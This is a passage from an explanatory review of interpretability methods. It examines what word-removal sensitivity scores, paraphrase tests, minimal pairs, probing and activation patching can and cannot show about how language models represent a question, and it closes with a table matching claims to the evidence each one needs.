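The main results held for math and multiple-choice questions in Gemma and for trivia in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping worked, but averaging the line break's vector had no effect. The written reasoning also contained confidence information, especially near its end, so the model had another source for it. Kumaran and colleagues tested only three models and did not test small rewordings of the prompts.

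The experiment is also narrower than its title may suggest. The prompt already contains the answer, and the vectors relate to how good that answer is. A word search usually tracks an answer that the model has not yet produced, so there is no line break after the answer yet.

### Models differ in how much they store

Other models rely on punctuation much less. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set tokens' vectors to zero, one layer at a time. They counted the periods and question marks as necessary in a layer if zeroing them ruined the answers, and as sufficient if the model still answered well with everything else at zero.

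Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. Part of the GPT-2 result is unsurprising because the question mark comes last in these puzzles, and the last token should matter in the final layers whatever it is.

Chauhan and colleagues' swap test avoids this problem by using the first period. They took the vector at the period after "Ben is purple" and put it at the period after "Dave is nice", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the transplanted fact rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma's answers hardly changed. They suggest that the difference may be due to how much text each model can read at once, or to how developers trained Gemma from a larger model, but did not test either idea.

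How much a model stores at a position is also different from how much attention that position receives. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that several small models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation. At a distance of five tokens, attention to these positions rose by 16% to 24%. Prediction did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, and it possibly got worse in Llama 3.2 3B. In OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

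Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words and punctuation contribute through what their vectors contain, and that attention scores are a poor guide to their importance. The patching results fit the first claim, but the test does not establish the second, because a model that already gets the information it uses from a comma would not benefit from attending to it more. They did not check whether attention also rose at the longer distances where they measured the effect on prediction.

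In a separate test, the researchers replaced function words or punctuation before a target word and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content tokens. Replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content tokens at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, but at none in Llama 3.2 1B. Replacing punctuation almost never did more damage in any of the three models. The replacement was a line break, which is an awkward choice because line breaks can store information too. The estimated effects also varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs.

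## What a sensitivity score says about how a model represents a question

A word search produces a ranking, and it is tempting to interpret the ranking as a description of how the model represents the question. Doing so relies on one of two inferences:

- The center inference: removing this word lowers confidence most, so the model's representation of the question centers on it.
- The absence inference: removing this word changes nothing, so the model does not represent it.

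Both inferences draw a conclusion about the model's internal vectors from a change in its output, and both need premises that the search does not test.

### From the top word to the center of the representation

Suppose a model gives "Buchanan" a probability of 0.90 when the question is "Who was president before Lincoln?" Deleting "before" lowers the probability to 0.08, and no other deletion lowers it as much. (The figures are invented.) The conclusion that the model's representation centers on "before" needs four premises:

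1. The removal took away the word and changed nothing else.
2. Confidence fell because the model read the question differently, not because it stopped answering in the expected format.
3. The word had its effect by itself, not only in combination with other words.
4. The word that affects the answer most also affects the representation most.

Removing a word almost always changes something else too. "Who was president Lincoln?" is broken English, so the model may be reacting partly to the broken grammar. Experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that deleting a comma or a line break also deletes whatever the model would have stored there. When Basu and Chakraborty changed the removal method, their verdict on the same explanation sometimes reversed.

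When a prompt change stops a model from answering in the expected format, its score can drop just as it would if the model had misread the question. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 paraphrased templates. On ARC-Challenge, they first took the option with the highest log-likelihood as Gemma-2-9B's answer. Its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. They then let the model write out its answer and had another model judge whether it was correct, and the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

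Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the scoring. But a judge records only whether an answer is right or wrong, so this does not show that the model's confidence was stable. The simplest test for a word-level search is to divide the answer's probability by the total probability of all competing answers, as in the Vienna example.

The third premise fails for "before" almost by definition, because the word does not identify a president without "Lincoln". The ranking between two such words is weak evidence of which one the representation centers on.

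The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a standard approximation that shows why it can fail:

change in log-probability ≈ gradient · change in the vector

The gradient has one number for each number in the vector, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the vector has only two numbers and the gradient is (2, 0). Removing word A changes the vector by (−1, 0), so the log-probability falls by 2. Removing word B changes it by (0, −5), so the log-probability stays the same. Word B changes the representation five times as much as word A, but its score is zero. The approximation holds only for small changes, but a large change can also leave the answer unchanged. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, for example, the network's strongest feature responded to the lettering, but its answer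 depended on the wheels.

### From no effect to absence

If removing a word barely changes a model's confidence, the model may still use the word when it is present, because it may be able to infer the missing word from the rest of the prompt. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models are surprisingly accurate on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options. Sometimes they use shallow shortcuts, but sometimes they infer the missing question and solve it. A model that can infer a whole question should also be able to infer a single word.

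Duplication has the same effect, as with "Vienna" and "Austria" in the river question.

A model can also represent information without using it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's vectors, recovered the letter counts with more than 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which a model had chosen the wrong candidate answer. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. An output-based test would not detect this information, because the output did not depend on it.

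### The classic case for ignored words

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study to use word importance to show that models ignore key words. It covers three neural networks, which answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. The researchers scored the question words with integrated gradients, using an empty question as the baseline, and then checked the scores by dropping, replacing and adding words.

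The image system correctly answered "very" to the question "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", but the scores suggested that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It gave the same answer when "symmetrical" was replaced with "spherical", and when the question was "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

Mudrakarta and colleagues then deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. They also tried replacing the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

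They also added phrases that should make no difference. Some, such as "in not a lot of words", contained words that had scored as influential, while others, such as "tell me" or "please answer", did not.

| Questions | Image system | Table system |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| With phrases containing influential words | 19.0% | 3.3% |
| With other phrases | 46.9% | 27.1% |

(The last two rows combine several phrases. They presumably count a question as correct only if the system answered it correctly with every phrase.)

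Across 1,000 attempts to mislead the passage system by adding a sentence to the passage, the failure rate was 63% when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the scores marked as important in the question, and 40% otherwise. This supports the scores, because they predicted behavior in a test that removed no words.

Swapping "symmetrical" for "spherical" directly tests the claim that the image system's answer did not depend on "symmetrical", so that claim needs no inference about representations. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the system did not understand the question, which requires something close to the absence inference. The system may have represented "symmetrical" without using it. It also had to choose one of 3,000 stock answers, so it could not object to a nonsensical question.

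Two of the headline numbers are also less striking than they look. The image system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, so the word "color" added only a little to what the system could guess from the image. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose the replacement subjects because those nouns consistently received low scores. Swapping in a plausible subject, such as another object in the picture, might have changed more answers.

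The added phrases are the strongest evidence that the systems relied on words that should not have mattered. The phrases were irrelevant but lowered accuracy far more than the control phrases did.

### A similar test on recent models

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) is the nearest repeat on recent models. It removes whole classes of words rather than single ones, and tests eight language models. In the main task, as in SNLI, a model chooses one of three logical relations between two sentences. The sentence pairs come from two collections, MNLI and ANLI. In MNLI, the older one, the second sentence often gives away the answer, for example through a "not" that signals a contradiction. For ANLI, people wrote sentences to fool strong models, which leaves fewer such cues.

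They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left without nouns:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (accuracy with full text − chance)

Chance is one in three. Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% on MNLI, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%.

Removing the nouns also pushed models toward a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% for the full text. Judged by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage, but the figure rose to 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the preferred answer. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from a shift in the preferred answer.

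They also created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, to check whether the models had simply memorized MNLI. Some pairs had the same kinds of cues as MNLI, and others avoided the best-known cues. The table shows the share kept without nouns.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs with cues | New pairs without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
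| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Most of these models lost at least 70% of their advantage on ANLI, so they use nouns more than a reader would conclude from the MNLI column alone. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much of its advantage on ANLI as on MNLI, but its results come from only 400 pairs per collection.

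The new pairs support the explanation that cues keep accuracy high on MNLI. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs with cues, although the gap was small for some. When the researchers left only the nouns and verbs, removing words such as "not", the pattern reversed in the seven models they tested this way. Those models kept 42% to 59% of their accuracy on the pairs with cues and 62% to 74% on the pairs without.

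With the full text, every model answered 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs correctly, so the models could draw the inference when they had no shortcut. Keeping the same answer after words are removed is therefore not evidence that a model fails to understand the question. The question may just have been answerable without those words.

Facts a model learned in training can also make up for missing text. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any of the evidence passages, probably because they had already learned many of the facts.

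### What a score does support

A sensitivity score directly supports only the claim that the model's output depends on this word in this prompt, given a particular method of removing the word and a particular measure of the output. For sampled answers, the change must also be larger than chance would produce.

A sensitivity score is enough to show that a model relies on an irrelevant detail. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) gives the example "John lives in France; what is his country's capital?" Changing "John" to "Mike" should make no difference. If it reliably changes the answer, the model relies on the irrelevant name, wherever and however it represents it. The same reasoning applies to the legal prompt whose answers were sensitive to a person's name.

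The test should swap an irrelevant word for an equally irrelevant one rather than delete it. Deleting "John" from "John lives in France" removes the subject, which could itself lower the probability of "Paris". If a swap reliably changes the answer, that disproves the claim that names never matter. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence, because it covers only those two names in that one prompt.

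### Repeating the search on paraphrases

A researcher who wants to make a claim about the question, rather than one wording of it, can reword the prompt several times and score the word in each version. Running the same prompt more times cannot replace this. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data and asked them to select genes. Each prompt produced very similar selections when repeated, but two similarly worded prompts produced different selections.

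Liu and Chu measured how much paraphrasing a prompt changes the log-probability of the correct answer. They tested 11 older or small models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each dataset and 12 templates with the same meaning. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap between two paraphrases was 2.49. A gap of that size makes the correct answer about 12 times more probable after one paraphrase than after the other. In most models, the template explained much more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did.

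These gaps partly reflect the answer format. Several templates end right after the options, without "Answer:" or an instruction to reply with a letter, so the next token might not be an answer.

A word's score can also be stable across wordings even when the starting confidence changes. Suppose the log-probability of "Buchanan" is −0.2 with one wording and −2.7 with another, and deleting "before" lowers them to −2.9 and −5.4. The starting values differ by 2.5, but the word's score is 2.7 in both cases. The researcher should therefore compare the drops, not the starting values.

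Liu and Chu argue that the sensitivity arises because language models push paraphrases apart instead of grouping them together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors of two paraphrases grew from nearly 0 to about 70 through the layers, while an image classifier brought pictures of the same class closer together. However, they scaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits any distance to 2, and evidently did not scale the language vectors, so the comparison is unequal. The growing distance between paraphrases may partly reflect longer vectors.

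The tests of small edits are more useful for choosing how to remove a word. Typing errors usually moved the vectors further than spacing and punctuation errors, and synonyms moved them least. This is a reason to replace a word with another real word rather than a misspelled one when testing how much its meaning matters.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied paraphrases on a much larger scale. They had Gemini-2.5-flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. The rewrites changed the sentence structure or style, or added irrelevant background, vague wording or typing errors. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

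Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores across the rewrites. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law:

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variation in average scores. A simpler explanation is that a single failure affects both numbers. If eleven answers all score 90, their average is 90 and their standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 20 instead, the average falls to about 84 and the standard deviation rises to about 20.

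Xie and colleagues also found that technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" were unusually common in instructions with high and stable scores. But they did not measure the effect of removing these words, so the pattern may arise because people use technical terms in clearer or easier requests.

They then had a program add such terms and directions to prompts, which lowered the standard deviation on all six types of task. For code, the standard deviation of the judged scores fell from 12.96 to 7.73. This experiment is better evidence because it changes the prompts, but it changes many words at once, and sometimes the task as well. One request to sort a list became a request for a particular sorting algorithm, which leaves less room for variety. In creative writing, the average score fell from 78.85 to 72.55.

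The study is useful mainly as a warning about how to choose paraphrases. A paraphrase that adds "roughly" or specifies a method slightly changes the question, which may change a word's score.

### Changing one meaning at a time

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in a single meaning. Replacing "before" with "after" in the Lincoln question keeps the sentence intact but changes the right answer from Buchanan to Johnson.

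The researcher can then check two predictions, that "Buchanan" becomes less probable and that "Johnson" becomes more probable. Damage to the sentence could easily make "Buchanan" less probable, but it is unlikely to make "Johnson", the answer the new meaning requires, more probable. A minimal pair is therefore much better evidence that the model used the word's meaning than a deletion is.

The two versions of the prompt should have the same number of tokens where possible. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares sentences with "was" and "is" but leaves out "will be", because the extra token alone would lower the sentence's total log-probability. A word search scores only the answer, so an extra token in the prompt would not count toward the score directly, but it would still shift the position of every later token.

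*Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions about which of two events in an article came first, and counted a pair as inconsistent if a model got either question wrong. Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on 57.6% of pairs and GPT-4o on 20.1%.

Those figures overstate how often the models treated "before" and "after" alike, because a model that gets both questions wrong has still changed its answer. The reported accuracies make it possible to separate pairs with one mistake from pairs with two. GPT-4o got 13.6% of the questions wrong, or 27.2 mistakes per 100 pairs. Those mistakes fell in only 20.1 pairs, so about 7 pairs had two mistakes and 13 had one. If the correct answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no", a single mistake means the model gave the same answer to both questions,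 which GPT-4o did in about 13% of pairs. The same calculation gives 46% for Llama-3-8B.

A model that gives the same answer to a question and its opposite may still represent the difference between them. When Kim and Hwang had the models write and answer the opposite question first, inconsistency fell to 32.7% for Llama-3-8B and 8.0% for GPT-4o. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning reduced it less, to 50.0% and 17.4%. The models could apparently distinguish "before" from "after" more often than their direct answers showed.

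### The same word in other questions

A model may have memorized who came before Lincoln, so the result for one question is weak evidence of how it handles "before" in general. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) avoids this problem with invented names. One item pairs the sentence "Wugfest started before Daxday" with a question about which event started first. A model can't know the answer in advance, so it has to use the connecting word. The researchers used 24 such words for time order and 12 prompt templates for each type of question.

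Testing other questions can also show where a word stops mattering, because a ranking of words from one type of question may not carry over to another. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) found that the models it tested were most sensitive to question words such as "what" overall, but to adjectives in yes-or-no questions.

### What probing and patching add

Probing can test whether the model's vectors contain information about a word. A researcher might train a probe on the vectors at the question mark to predict whether the question contained "before" or "after". If the probe succeeds on new questions, the information is present at that position, even if deleting the word doesn't change the answer.

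However, the probe may itself have learned the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does almost as well on random labels as on the real property is probably memorizing words. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the full prompt largely determines the vectors that follow, so a probe's success may show only that the text can be recovered from them.

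To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, Elazar and colleagues removed from the model's vectors the directions that predicted a property and measured how the model's behavior changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They concluded that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with the property's importance to the task.

Newer models show the same gap. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) removed a part of the vectors that carried information about whether an answer was correct, and only 1.5% of predictions changed, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models solved. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes often recovered a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had little effect on the words it predicted.

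A failed probe is not proof of absence either, because the information may be in a form that this type of probe cannot detect.

Patching directly tests whether the model uses a piece of information. In the Lincoln example, the researcher would patch the question mark's vector from the "before" question into the "after" question and see whether the answer changes from Johnson to Buchanan. The text stays intact, and the researcher also learns where the information is.

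Liu and Chu used a coarse form of patching on their paraphrases, overwriting one prompt's vectors with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average gap from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. They take this as proof that the distance between the vectors causes the sensitivity. But copying one run's vectors into another is bound to make the outputs more alike, especially in the later layers, so the result does not show which difference between the prompts mattered.

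A patch can also miss information that the model stores at several positions, and it transfers everything in the vector, not only the meaning under study. Suitable pairs can also be scarce. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) started from 4,588 generated samples and found only 71 pairs whose positions matched and whose outputs differed enough to patch.

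Neither method defines what it means for a representation to "center on" a word. A researcher could define the center as the word whose replacement most changes the vectors at the last position, or as the word whose information, when patched, has the largest effect on the answer. These definitions may pick different words, so researchers who make claims about the center need to specify which definition they are using.

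| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does word removal alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on this word, in this prompt and under this removal method | A change larger than chance would produce | Yes |
| The output depends on an irrelevant detail | A reliable change after swapping it for an equally irrelevant one | Yes, if the removal is a swap |
| The word matters however the question is phrased | Similar scores across paraphrases | Only if repeated on each paraphrase |
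| The model uses the word's meaning | A minimal pair in which the answer changes as the new meaning requires | No, deletion is not enough |
| The model handles the word correctly in general | Minimal pairs in many questions, including some with invented names | No |
| The output does not depend on the word's information | No change after several kinds of swap, or after removing duplicates and clues to the word | No, a single zero score is not enough |
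| The model represents the word's information at a later position | A probe that succeeds there and beats its controls | No |
| The model uses the information at that position | Patching or removing it, with controls | No |
| The model does not represent the word | Failure of many kinds of probe, which is still not proof | No |
| The representation centers on the word | A definition of "centers", and a comparison of all the words inside the model | No |
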